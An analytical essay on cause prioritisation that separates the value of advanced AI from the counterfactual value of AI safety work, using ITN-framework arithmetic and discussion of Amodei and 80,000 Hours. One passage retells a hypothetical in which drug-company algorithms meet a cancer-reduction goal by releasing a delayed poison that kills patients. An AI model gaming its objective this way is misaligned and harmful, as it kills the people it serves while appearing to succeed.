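# Separating the value of advanced AI from the value added by AI safety work

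## What is being measured

AI safety work is research, policy and engineering that aims to lower the chance of advanced AI causing a catastrophe. The value of that work differs from the value of advanced AI itself, but people comparing the world's problems can easily confuse the two. The simplest form of this mistake is to reason that AI could cure most diseases, that curing them would be worth an enormous amount, and that AI safety is therefore worth that much.

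The premise about disease has prominent backers. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*, he expects cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to become "relics of the past". Drug makers are less sure. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said he had tried roughly 50 AI companies on 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own. Others in the industry point out that testing and regulatory review take up most of the 10 to 12 years a new drug needs.

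These doubts concern the size and timing of the benefit. Even if Amodei is right about both, the inference leaves out how far the cures depend on safety work. His forecast holds only "if we do this right", and safety work is presumably part of doing it right. But companies are building AI anyway. If they had a good chance of doing it right with no safety work at all, most of the expected value of the cures would exist without it.

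The answer affects where people choose to work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, ranks the risks from advanced AI highest among the world's problems in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. The same article cites a 2016 judgement that AI would bring "huge upsides" as well as new existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Longtermists should work on AI*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, argues that even most biologists should move into AI if they give great weight to future generations and want to maximise their impact. Both the upsides and the risks make AI important, but how much of each counts towards the value of safety work is a narrower question, and the definitions in the usual ranking method settle much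 of it.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

80,000 Hours compares problems by three factors. Its version for general readers, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, puts them as questions: how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long; how many people and resources already go to it; and how easy it would be to make progress. The technical version, *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, starts from the expected good done per extra unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of someone's labour, because this is what a donor or job-seeker wants to know. It is hard to estimate directly, so the framework breaks it into parts.

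*Scale* is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. *Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the remaining problem that a given increase in resources, in this framework a doubling of direct effort, would solve. *Neglectedness* is how few resources already go to the problem. It matters because people take the best opportunities first, so an extra dollar achieves more where less has been spent. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with yearly spending of about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million against factory farming. An extra $1 million would increase spending on global health by about 0.0003 percent and spending against factory farming by at least 1 percent.

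According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on the method (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness), Holden Karnofsky devised the original version around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative one in late 2014. Cotton-Barratt's version defines each factor as a ratio:

- scale = good done / percent of the problem solved
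- tractability = percent of the problem solved / percent increase in resources
- neglectedness = percent increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiply the three together and the intermediate terms cancel. "Percent of the problem solved" stands below the line in the first ratio and above it in the second. "Percent increase in resources" stands below the line in the second and above it in the third. What remains is

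good done / extra person or dollar,

which is the quantity that the donor wanted. Even critics of the method accept this much: *Against neglectedness*, an essay whose complaint is that effective altruists give neglectedness too much weight, starts from the same three ratios.

The terms cancel only if "the problem" means the same thing in all three ratios. 80,000 Hours makes this point about scale and neglectedness, telling readers to assess them together, under one definition. Analysts can choose the measure. For example, 80,000 Hours allows them to define scale as the good done by solving a tenth of a problem, provided that the other factors are defined to match.

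### The running example

A small numerical example makes the quantities easier to distinguish. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

Suppose a good AI future, with the cures and other benefits people hope for, is worth 100 units, a world without advanced AI is worth 10, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If companies develop advanced AI without any safety work, the chance of the good future is 80 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. Safety work raises the chance of the good future to 85 percent. Multiplying the value of each outcome by its chance and adding the results gives an expected value of 80 units for development without safety work and 85 units with it.

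Four quantities follow, and each of them could pass in conversation for "what is at stake with AI".

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net value of AI with safety work | 85 − 10 | 75 |
| Whole upside of AI | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Risk left to remove | 100 − 80 | 20 |
| Change that safety work makes | 85 − 80 | 5 |

The net value, 75, is the difference between a world where advanced AI arrives along with safety work and a world where it never arrives. The whole upside, 90, is the difference between a guaranteed good AI future and a world without advanced AI. No available plan can guarantee that future, but of the four values, 90 is probably the closest to what people have in mind when they picture the end of disease. The risk left to remove, 20, is the value perfect safety work would add once development is going ahead. Actual safety work in the example adds 5.

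That last figure is the *counterfactual value* of safety work, meaning the value of the world with the work minus its value under the *default*, which is what would happen without the work. A default has to specify which work is missing. Here all safety work is missing and development carries on unchanged, which gives 80. If only the work of charities and governments were missing, and companies supplied some safety for their own reasons, the value under the default would be higher and the counterfactual value smaller.

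Without safety work, the net value would be 70 instead of 75, so safety work adds 5. Crediting it with the entire 75 overstates its contribution by a factor of 15, and crediting it with the whole upside of 90 does so by a factor of 18.

The example is deliberately simple. It has only one kind of good future, so it leaves out *steering work*, which aims to change which benefits AI brings, or who receives them, if no catastrophe happens. Successful steering would raise the value of the good future above 100 without changing the probabilities. The example also ignores timing, so a good future counts the same whether it arrives in 2040 or 2060. That is a large simplification for anyone whose main concern is people who are ill now.

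### How the value of safety gets inflated

The value of safety work gets inflated when factors are multiplied together, because the error is harder to see there. Hardly anyone who had seen the table would write down 90 as that value directly.

The tractability of AI risk is naturally expressed as the share of the risk that safety work removes. In the example, safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 15 percent, which removes a quarter of the risk. The value of that work is a quarter of 20, the risk left to remove, which is 5. An analyst who estimates scale by asking how much better the world would be if the AI problem were out of the way might have the cures in mind and use the whole upside, 90, instead. A quarter of 90 is 22.5, which is 4.5 times the correct value.

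The analyst has multiplied the good done per percent *of the whole upside* by the percent *of the risk* removed. These are percentages of different things, so this is the same error as multiplying a price per kilogram by a weight in pounds.

If the analyst defines the problem as "getting from a world without advanced AI to a good AI future", then 90 is the correct scale, and tractability has to be a share of that same 90. Safety work contributes 5 of the 90, or 5.6 percent, and multiplying 90 by 5.6 percent gives 5 again. Either scale gives the right result when both factors use it. *ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025), a guide to the pitfalls of such rough estimates, gives the same advice for the whole framework, which is to adjust any one of the three factors until it is consistent with the other two.

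The size of the error depends on how likely a catastrophe would be without safety work. The mixed calculation gives 22.5 whatever that likelihood is, because neither the 25 percent nor the 90 depends on it. If the risk without safety work were 2 percent instead of 20, removing a quarter of it would be worth half a unit, and 22.5 would be 45 times the correct value. If the risk were 90 percent, removing a quarter of it would be worth 22.5 units, and there would be no error. The mistake therefore overstates the value of safety work most for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely.

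Whether this inflation would change a ranking depends on its size. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems are at least 4 points apart, and treats a gap of 3 or less as closer to a tie. Inflation of 4.5 times adds about 1.3 points, which would rarely overturn a gap that the organisation trusts. Inflation of 45 times adds about 3.3 points, which could make a near-tie look like a clear win.

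The error is usually harder to see in real estimates, because "percent" can mean either percentage points or a share of the existing risk. The 2026 LessWrong post *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* informally estimates what an hour of safety research is worth. Its middle estimate assumes that about 500 billion years of human life are at stake and that five years of research has a 50 percent chance of achieving "a 5% reduction in risk". The product, 500 billion × 0.5 × 0.05, is 12.5 billion years of life. The post doesn't say how high the risk is initially. If "5%" means five percentage points, say from 20 percent down to 15, the multiplication is correct. If it means a twentieth of the existing risk, say from 20 percent down to 19, the result is five times too high, and the post's final estimate of about five minutes' work for each life saved should be nearer twenty-five.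 Treating a relative reduction as percentage points can only inflate the estimated value of the research, whereas ordinary uncertainty can move it either way, so the distinction matters even though the writer concedes in the comments that all the numbers have "gigantic error bars".

The same mismatch can arise when estimating neglectedness. Lizka's example is the field called improving institutional decision-making. An analyst might measure its importance by how valuable it would be if the world's key institutions were saner, but measure its neglectedness by counting only the people who work explicitly under that label. The estimate then leaves out everyone else whose work makes institutions saner, so the field looks more neglected than it is. The parallel for AI would be to set the scale at everything good that AI could bring and then count only the safety researchers working on it. Most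 of the effort that moves the world from 10 towards 100 is *capability work*, which makes AI systems able to do more, and the companies pay for it. 80,000 Hours does permit an analyst to count only direct effort, the effort that people consciously aim at a problem. The analyst must then use a lower figure for tractability, since extra direct effort speeds things up less where most of the progress comes from elsewhere. In the running example, that figure drops from 25 percent to 5.6 percent.

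Lizka also describes a "cause-stuffing pump", which raises a problem's score by redrawing its boundary. Suppose the problem of vaccinating 100 particular people is expanded to include 100,000 more who are extremely hard to reach, perhaps because they live in a war zone. Importance goes up about 1,000 times. Neglectedness barely changes, because hardly anyone was working on the added group. Many analysts lower tractability by a factor of 100 at most, following a rule of thumb that problems rarely differ by more than that. The enlarged problem now looks at least ten times as good a target as the original, although the next dollar would go to the same 100 people.

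Lizka worries that this happens unintentionally when a field has unclear boundaries and a grand description of success. *ITN 201* discusses preparation for an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress that feeds on itself. People can easily describe success there as an ideal use of all the resources beyond Earth, and forget to ask whether anyone has a plan for achieving that. The same can happen with AI safety. When "prevent an AI catastrophe" becomes "secure a good AI future", the cures are counted too, and the scale rises from 20 to 90 even though safety researchers are doing the same work.

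Lizka allows that a broad definition can still be the better choice where working on the larger problem gives unusual leverage over all of it. A narrow definition can also mislead. The figure of 20 is what *perfect* safety work would be worth, and Lizka doubts that any amount of investment in technical alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) could reduce the risk from rogue AI to about zero. An analyst who accepts this could shrink the scale to the removable part of the risk, say 10 of the 20 units. The share that safety work removes would then rise from 25 to 50 percent, and the product would still be 5.

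### Double counting

An analyst who gets the 5 right can still go wrong afterwards, on setting it beside the value of other efforts and adding up.

In the running example, removing all safety work lowers the expected value from 85 to 80, a loss of 5. Removing development instead means there is no advanced AI, which lowers the value from 85 to 10, a loss of 75. Crediting each effort with the loss from its removal gives a total of 80, which is more than the whole gain of 75 over a world without advanced AI.

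The surplus of 5 comes from *double counting*, which means crediting the same benefit in full to two or more efforts and then adding the credits. Development alone raises the value of the world by 70, from 10 to 80. Safety work alone adds nothing, assuming it has no use without advanced AI to make safe. The last 5 units exist only when both efforts are present, so each subtraction includes them.

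Both subtractions are correct. A donor considering funding safety work should look at the 5 if development will go ahead regardless. A government deciding whether to allow advanced AI at all should look at the 75 if it expects safety work to come with it. It is a mistake to put the two figures in one column as though they were shares of a total.

The surplus is small in this example because safety work makes a modest difference. Suppose the chance of a good future were 40 percent without safety work and still 85 percent with it. Removing safety work would then lose 45, and removing development would still lose 75. The two credits would sum to 120, but the actual gain would still be 75. Adding the credits makes less sense the more development depends on safety work for a good result.

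(80,000 Hours also warns of "double counting", in connection with the informal version of its framework, but there the term seems to mean letting one consideration raise a problem's score under two factors.)

### Four views of what safety may claim

The arithmetic gives the four quantities, but there are four views on which of them should be credited to safety and steering work. On the first, safety work gets credit for the whole value of a good AI future, because that future cannot come about unless the technology is safe. On the second, it gets credit only for the change it makes, which is 5 in the running example. On the third, development and safety work produce the result jointly and should divide the credit, for instance by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. On the fourth, the benefits belong to development and any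 delay counts against safety work. *The costs of caution* illustrates the harm of delay by arguing that a cure for cancer that people might have expected in 2200 has a good chance of arriving within years of AI systems that can do human research work.

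## The view that safety may claim the whole value of a good AI future

Some people who credit safety work with the whole value of a good AI future have a larger problem in mind than the risk of catastrophe, such as "making the arrival of advanced AI go well". Solving that problem would secure the cures, the wealth and all the other benefits that make up the upside of 90 in the running example, so these people are not necessarily making an arithmetic mistake.

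Organisations that recommend AI safety work describe it this broadly. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) describes people in the field as aiming to "maximise the chance of a positive outcome, while reducing the chance of catastrophe". Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, a page for charitable donors, sets out a technical challenge, getting AI systems to do what people want, and a political one, which includes sharing the resulting wealth fairly. Sharing the wealth fairly goes beyond preventing a catastrophe and is partly steering work.

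A broad definition proves little if the benefits would arrive without safety work, so the case also needs the premise that they would not. Wiblin (2017), in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, illustrates this premise with a deliberately simple story. A drug company gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. They produce a compound that does very well in early tests, and people everywhere start taking it. Years later, a timer built into the molecule releases a poison that kills everyone who took the drug. They die before they are old enough to develop cancer, so the algorithms have met their goal. In this story the same drug prevents cancer and kills the people who take it, and early tests don't reveal the danger, so nobody could get the benefit without the safety work. Wiblin concludes that learning to control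 such systems could mean "the difference between enormous wealth, happiness and health" and the ruin of the conditions that people need to thrive, which, taken literally, is the full distance from 0 to 100.

The 2022 essay *Longtermists should work on AI*, by Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace, who wrote up Campos's ideas, comes closest to claiming the whole value of a good AI future for safety work. Campos sees three possible results of building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It could have the wrong goals and kill everyone, have the wrong goals but do no harm, or have the right goals and speed up the growth of whatever people value. Because growth compounds, a small early increase makes an enormous difference later. Campos argues that spreading effort over several causes makes sense only when the causes are comparable, and that no other cause has upsides and downsides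 as large as AI's. He expects work on AI to beat the next best option even after other people have taken the easiest opportunities.

That last step doesn't follow, because the size of the outcomes doesn't establish the return on the work. One reader objected in the comments that the essay covers importance but not tractability. Campos replied that there was no reason to assume other risks were a hundred times easier to reduce. But he thinks people who expect AI to have the right goals by default should work on the political arrangements around AI and on getting it sooner. So if the default is good, the upside becomes a reason for steering work and capability work, and the essay no longer gives a reason to work on safety.

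### What 80,000 Hours has counted

80,000 Hours has published several profiles of AI as a problem, and the older ones explain the score for each factor. Wiblin's profile gave AI 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The only reason given for the scale score is an estimate that machine intelligence had a 1 to 10 percent chance of causing a serious catastrophe within 100 years. For solvability, Wiblin estimates that doubling the effort would cut the existing risk by around 1 percent, so the two figures can be used together because both are about risk.

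With the running example's values, a 1 to 10 percent chance of losing a future worth 100 units is an expected loss of 1 to 10 units. A doubling that would have cost about $10 million a year at the time would remove 1 percent of that loss, which is worth 0.01 to 0.1 units. Counting 1 percent of the whole upside instead would have given 0.9 units, 9 to 90 times as much. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, this change would have added about two to four points to a score that was one point below the maximum.

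In the next profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Hilton opens the entry on scale by granting that AI could do "a huge amount of good". He then bases his assessment of scale on the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, which he puts at around 10 percent. He is very unsure of this number and reports that some experts put it as low as 0.5 percent and others well above 50 percent.

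80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) has no scores. It begins with the promise of "astonishing prosperity", medical breakthroughs and new tools against climate change, but its argument has five steps, none of which includes these benefits: AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, this could transform society, the transformation could be very fast, it would bring major challenges that include existential risks, and work on those challenges is neglected but can succeed.

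| Profile | Risk of catastrophe | What more effort would achieve | People working on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, 2017 | 1 to 10 percent within 100 years | Doubling it cuts the risk by about 1 percent | Fewer than 100 |
| Hilton, 2022 | About 10 percent within 100 years | "Moderately tractable", no figure | About 300 |
| Qureshi, 2026 | Cites other people's estimates | "Tractable", no figure | A few thousand |

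All three profiles describe the benefits but base the ranking on the risk. The new one is less explicit than the old because it has no scores, so readers have to work out what the ranking depends on. It also describes the work as addressing the risks and, more broadly, making "the future of AI go well", and it describes a possible future in which people handle AI wisely and perhaps spread to the stars. A reader could easily conclude that safety work produces this flourishing future, although Qureshi doesn't claim that.

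Giving What We Can's page is more ambiguous. Its section on the scale of AI's potential *impact* includes explosive growth and an abundance of wealth as well as extinction, but ends by calling the scale of the *negative* impact extremely large. Further down, Giving What We Can tells donors that AI receives far less money than other causes "with comparable scale", without specifying whether it means the scale of the whole impact or only the negative impact.

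### When safety earns the whole sum

The claim holds in a pessimistic variant of the running example, where the chance of a good future without safety work is 0 instead of 80 percent and all other values stay the same. Developing AI without safety work then leads to certain catastrophe, worth 0, and safety work raises the expected value to 85. Safety work therefore adds 85 units, 10 more than the 75 that AI and safety work together add to a world without advanced AI. The extra 10 is the value of the world people already have, which unsafe AI would have destroyed. Safety work saves most of that value and also secures the benefits of AI.

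Those 10 units could stand for a world that still improves. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, thinks that people will probably solve problems like poverty and disease eventually, so long as civilisation continues. He writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an existential catastrophe would prevent such progress forever. If he is right, safety work protects the cures that medicine would have found slowly without AI, as well as those that AI might bring sooner.

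The table varies only the chance of a good future without safety work. The chance with safety work stays at 85 percent, so AI's net value stays at 75.

| Chance of a good future without safety work | Expected value without safety work | Safety work adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 85 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 75 |
| 40 percent | 40 | 45 |
| 80 percent | 80 | 5 |

Whether safety work can claim AI's whole net value depends on *p*, the chance in the left-hand column written as a fraction. Safety work adds 85 − 100*p*. This equals AI's net value when *p* is 10 percent, because unsafe development is then worth 10, the same as no advanced AI. Below 10 percent, unsafe AI is worse than none, and safety work adds more than AI's net value. Above 10 percent, safety work's share of the net value falls steadily as *p* rises.

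The default also depends on what the companies do. The figure of 85 assumes that they build advanced AI even though disaster is certain. If they would instead wait until someone had made the technology safe, the default would be a world without advanced AI, worth 10, and safety work would add exactly 75. The most natural reading of the claim is probably that nobody would dare to use advanced AI without safety work. That reading is hard to reconcile with the billions the industry was already spending on capability when Wiblin and Hilton wrote their profiles.

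People disagree about how close to 0 the true chance of success is. Qureshi argues that people can't assume their institutions will cope well by default, and points to the slow response to early warnings about COVID-19 and to close calls with nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to doubt that the chance is near 100 percent, but civilisation survived both, so they do little to show that it is near 0. 80,000 Hours cites more optimistic estimates. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 5 percent or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent on average, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38 percent.

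These figures don't directly measure the risk without safety work. Respondents presumably allowed for the safety work they expected, so their estimates without any would be higher. 80,000 Hours also thinks that the 2022 forecasters would be more worried today, since powerful AI now looks closer. But somebody who puts the risk at 5 percent can accept the pessimistic variant only by believing that catastrophe would be certain without safety work and that safety work will prevent it about 95 percent of the time. Some people may believe that, but it is a much stronger claim than that AI is dangerous.

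Even if the pessimistic variant is right, the 85 units are the value of all safety work combined. If catastrophe were certain at the current level of effort, and doubling that effort removed 1 percent of the risk, as Wiblin estimated, the doubling would add 1 unit. His estimate dates from when the field had fewer than 100 people and is no longer reliable, but someone deciding whether to join or fund the field needs an estimate of what additional work would add, which a proof that the whole future depends on safety work doesn't provide.

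### Whether aligned AI would solve the other problems

Safety work could be credited with still more value if a good AI would also solve the problems that other causes address. 80,000 Hours argues a mild form of this, that AI would probably shape every other challenge society faces, so handling it responsibly could be a large part of dealing with many of them.

Some people take a stronger view, that work on malaria, factory farming or nuclear weapons is now close to useless. They defend it in three ways. Optimists expect AI to be aligned with people's goals and to solve these problems better than people could. Pessimists expect misaligned AI to kill everyone, in which case the other problems won't matter. Those unsure which to expect argue that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so charities should save their money and wait.

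The optimists' argument assumes that more intelligence is the main thing missing. For malaria this is fairly plausible, since no industry has an interest in using AI to make the parasite harder to kill. But a new drug still has to be manufactured and delivered to patients. Effective HIV drugs already exist, and people go without them when governments cut the programmes that deliver them. Factory farming is a harder case. AI might make it cheap to grow meat from animal cells, but shoppers have been slow to accept substitutes. Meat companies will have AI too, and could use it to make factory farms bigger and more profitable, and an AI aligned with what most people want today might well help them do so.

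Timing also matters, because a bed net against malaria lasts about three years. Nets that a charity hands out in 2026 will protect people until about 2029, whatever AI can do in 2035. The argument also counts against safety research. If researchers should leave factory farming to a future aligned AI because it will do the job better, they could for the same reason leave it the safety problems that remain once it exists.

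The pessimists' argument holds only if doom is very likely. At Hilton's figure of 10 percent, work on malaria keeps its value in the other 90 percent of cases. Nuclear war would also make most charitable work pointless, yet hardly anyone concludes that charities should work only on preventing it.

Organisations that pause their work while they wait lose staff and expertise, and some knowledge, such as what makes a chicken suffer, will probably stay useful however much the economy changes. Confident predictions of total change have also failed before. In 1951, for example, Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: the extinction of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly of all the major weapons.

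All three arguments rest on the premises that the value of the future depends on how the arrival of AI goes, and that only direct work on AI can affect how it goes. Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. For example, systems that watch for new pathogens would help against a pandemic designed with AI. Animal advocates and moral philosophers can influence the values that people build into AI.

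People who favour AI work can answer some of these objections well. They can drop the claim that other work is useless and say that AI outweighs it. Even if AI reduced the expected value of work on farm animals by only 50 to 90 percent, many donors would still have reason to move their money. They can also dispute the details, for example by arguing that factories for cultivated meat might be built within a couple of years once AI had designed an efficient process and investors could see that it worked. Law and public taste would then be the main obstacles.

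However, a uniform discount would be a mistake because AI makes some other work more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does modest good while few people know how to make such weapons, but would do much more once others could learn how from AI. The claim that AI outweighs everything else is the most defensible of these answers, but it is about what the next dollar or year of work achieves. To assess it for safety work, a donor still needs to know how likely a good future is without that work.

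### One cure in three accounts

Suppose ending malaria accounts for 4 of the 100 units of value in the good AI future. A global health charity puts the scale of malaria at 4 units. An AI company counts the same 4 units among the benefits of its technology, and a safety organisation that claims the whole value of that future counts them again. Together, the three claim 12 units for ending malaria, which is worth only 4.

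Subtracting the default gives smaller numbers. With both development and safety work, the chance of the good future is 85 percent, so the expected value of ending malaria through AI is 3.4 units. Without safety work it is 3.2. Safety work therefore adds 0.2 units, a twentieth of its value under the whole-upside claim. That 0.2 is already included in the 3.4 units that would be lost if nobody developed AI. The health charity's added value comes from preventing illness and death before AI ends the disease, and it is larger if AI takes longer than people hope.

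80,000 Hours avoids most of this overlap by naming the AI entries in its list of problems after dangers: power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and catastrophic AI misuse. Global health, factory farming and climate change are separate entries. If the AI entries also covered cures that AI might help find, malaria would come under both AI and global health. Some of the risks still overlap. Engineered pandemics have their own entry, but Qureshi includes easier access to biological weapons among the dangers of AI, so a pandemic designed with AI's help could come under either heading.

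People often use the argument that AI will cure malaria both to lower their estimate of the value of health work and to raise their estimate of the value of safety work. These two adjustments are hard to combine. If the cure is likely to arrive whatever safety researchers do, long-term work on malaria loses much of its value, but safety work gets credit for only the 0.2. If the cure depends entirely on safety work, as in the pessimistic variant, safety work gets credit for 3.4. Only somebody who expects AI to fail without safety work and to succeed with it can make both adjustments in full. Amodei, who regards many of AI's benefits as close to inevitable, could consistently lower his estimate of the value of long-term health work, but he would also have to lower his estimate of safety work's share of the cures.

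## The view that safety may claim only the change it makes

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) mostly describes a world where AI has ended most disease and lifted billions of people out of poverty, but it opens with Amodei's reasons for talking mainly about risks. One is that people have more leverage over the risks than over the benefits. The development of AI and "many (not all) of its benefits" seem inevitable to him, "unless the risks derail everything", because powerful market forces drive them. He sees the risks as not settled in advance, and thinks people can greatly change how likely they are.

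The argument can be set out in four lines:

1. Companies will develop AI and deliver many of its benefits whatever anyone else does, unless a catastrophe prevents it.
2. People can greatly change the chance of a catastrophe.
3. Effort does the most good where it changes the outcome most.
4. So people who want AI to go well should put their effort into the risks.

Amodei doesn't state the principle about where effort does the most good. He is also explaining what his company talks about, whereas the conclusion here also covers what people work on. But he uses similar reasoning later in the essay, when he asks how much extra intelligence would speed up science. He points out that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. Applied to AI, the idea is that companies already pay for plenty of capability work, while safety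 work is in short supply.

The qualifier "unless the risks derail everything" supports part of the view that safety work may claim the whole upside. If a catastrophe would destroy the cures along with everything else, preventing it saves the cures too. Amodei even calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. But safety work can claim the whole upside only in the cases where it makes the difference. Imagine 100 worlds like the one in the running example. In 80 of them, the good future arrives with or without safety work, and in 15 a catastrophe happens either way. In the other 5, safety work turns a catastrophe into the good future, so it deserves credit for all 100 units, including the cures. Across all 100 worlds, that averages 5 units per world.

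### The formula

The same reasoning gives a general formula:

value added = change in the chance of success × (value of success − value of catastrophe)

In the running example, once companies are developing advanced AI, the only possible outcomes are success and catastrophe, so every percentage point that safety work adds to the chance of success comes off the chance of catastrophe. The value added is 0.05 × (100 − 0), or 5 units. The world without advanced AI, worth 10, doesn't enter the calculation because companies build AI with or without the safety work.

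The value added by safety work does depend on the value of a catastrophe, which needn't be 0. If a catastrophe left survivors in a world worth 5 units, the same safety work would add 4.75 units. If it led to something worse than extinction, such as a permanent and brutal tyranny worth −50, the work would add 7.5.

The formula does not include the chance of catastrophe, although that chance often dominates arguments about AI safety. Safety work has no value if the risk is 20 percent and nobody can change it, however bad the catastrophe would be, but it is worth 1 unit if the risk is 2 percent and the work can halve it. The size of the risk only limits how much safety work can be worth, since the work cannot remove more risk than there is. So someone who is 99 percent sure of catastrophe and thinks nothing can help has no more reason to fund safety work than someone who thinks there is no danger.

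### Which benefits will arrive anyway

The claim that markets will deliver the benefits is strongest for rich countries. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Amodei on it in a 2026 interview. Tennessee's legislature had just received a bill that would make it an offence to train AI to provide emotional support, and Patel thought that moral panics and bad politics could easily block the benefits of AI. Amodei called the bill dumb but wasn't very worried. He said regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and can make a lot of money. His example was a policy fight he is losing, over restricting sales of AI chips to China. He said the restrictions fit the beliefs of almost everyone in Congress, yet the sales continue because so much money is at stake.

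The chip example shows that money can defeat a new restriction on something companies already sell. It is weaker evidence about medicines, which companies can't sell until a regulator approves them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) takes this obstacle more seriously. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and Amodei expects AI to jam that process with new candidates unless governments reform it. He suggests, for example, that regulators decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. For the technologies that AI speeds up, as opposed to AI itself, he worries more that regulation will slow progress than that it will miss important risks.

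If he is right, the new drugs are close to inevitable, but when they will arrive isn't settled. People may also be able to choose the pace of AI development. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calls the transition humanity is entering "both turbulent and inevitable". But *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), a post on the blog thezvi, describes a debate about when it would be prudent to pace the development of the most advanced systems, and that debate would make little sense if nobody could affect the timing. The safest reading of "inevitable" is that the benefits will come at some point if there is no catastrophe.

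On that reading, the premise also limits what any single AI company may claim credit for. If cures would come without Anthropic, its capability work adds value only by making them arrive sooner or work better.

### What steering work may claim

Amodei's "not all" is as important as his "many". Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that the good world he describes will take huge effort, both to prevent the risks and to realise the benefits fully. This fits poorly with the idea that the risks are the only obstacle. In the chapters on poverty and government, he explains where he thinks the extra effort has to go.

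He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent new technology, because economies depend on human institutions, many of them corrupt or weak. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, against about $75,000 in the United States. He guesses that maybe 50 percent of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, but only with a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy. He told Patel that getting the benefits to the developing world "won't happen on its own", and he worried that someone in rural Mississippi might miss out too.

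Not every benefit needs this help. Mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without charity because people wanted to buy them. Some medical advances would also make delivery easier. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose takes less organisation than treating people each time they catch the disease, and releasing mosquitoes that can't carry it might take only a few central actions. So what would happen without steering work differs between benefits, and that work can claim more credit where buyers are poor and delivery is difficult.

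Amodei's hopes for growth can be used to separate the value of AI from the value that safety work adds. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20 percent a year, half from technology spreading naturally and half from governments making better economic decisions with AI's help. He stresses that this is "not what happens by default". After ten years, an income of $2,000 would reach about $12,400 at 20 percent annual growth, or about $5,200 at 10 percent. If the growth from technology spreading came anyway, work that persuaded governments to adopt good AI advice could be credited with only the difference, about $7,200 per person.

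He is most doubtful about peace and democracy. He expects AI to push towards better health and less poverty, but sees no strong reason to expect a similar push towards democracy. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which are useful to autocrats. He thinks the triumph of liberal democracy is not guaranteed and perhaps not likely.

If the default outcome is poor, it could be improved a lot, but that doesn't show that anyone can improve it. Amodei's own examples are discouraging. American policymakers once believed that free trade would make China more liberal, and many people expected the internet to favour democracy. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining, which he admits would be very difficult.

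An analyst might count work against a permanent AI-backed dictatorship twice. If the analyst treats such a dictatorship as a catastrophe, work against it is safety work and raises the chance of success. That work can't also count as steering that makes the good future better.

Suppose AI designs a malaria vaccine that would prevent 400,000 deaths a year if everyone at risk received it. With only markets and existing aid, the vaccine reaches nine-tenths of the people at risk ten years after its invention and never reaches the rest. With a delivery campaign, it reaches everyone after six years. Over the first 30 years, the vaccine prevents 7.2 million deaths without the campaign (20 years at 360,000) and 9.6 million with it (24 years at 400,000). The campaign may claim the difference, 2.4 million. The earlier start accounts for 1.6 million and the wider reach for 0.8 million.

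This assumes there is no catastrophe. With an 85 percent chance of the good future, the campaign's expected contribution is about 2 million deaths prevented. Likewise, in the running example, steering work that raised the value of the good future from 100 to 106 would have an 85 percent chance of adding 6 units, or 5.1 units in expectation, slightly more than the 5 that safety work adds.

This limits what the leverage argument shows. It gives people a reason to work on the risks rather than on benefits that markets will deliver, but it doesn't justify neglecting the benefits that markets won't deliver. Someone choosing between steering and safety therefore has to estimate the value of both.

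### How much safety work changes the odds

Amodei's essays give less support for the premise that people can greatly change the risks than for the premise about markets. *Machines of Loving Grace* asserts it without an estimate. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the kind of action he has in mind. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He compares this to how aviation authorities certify aircraft.

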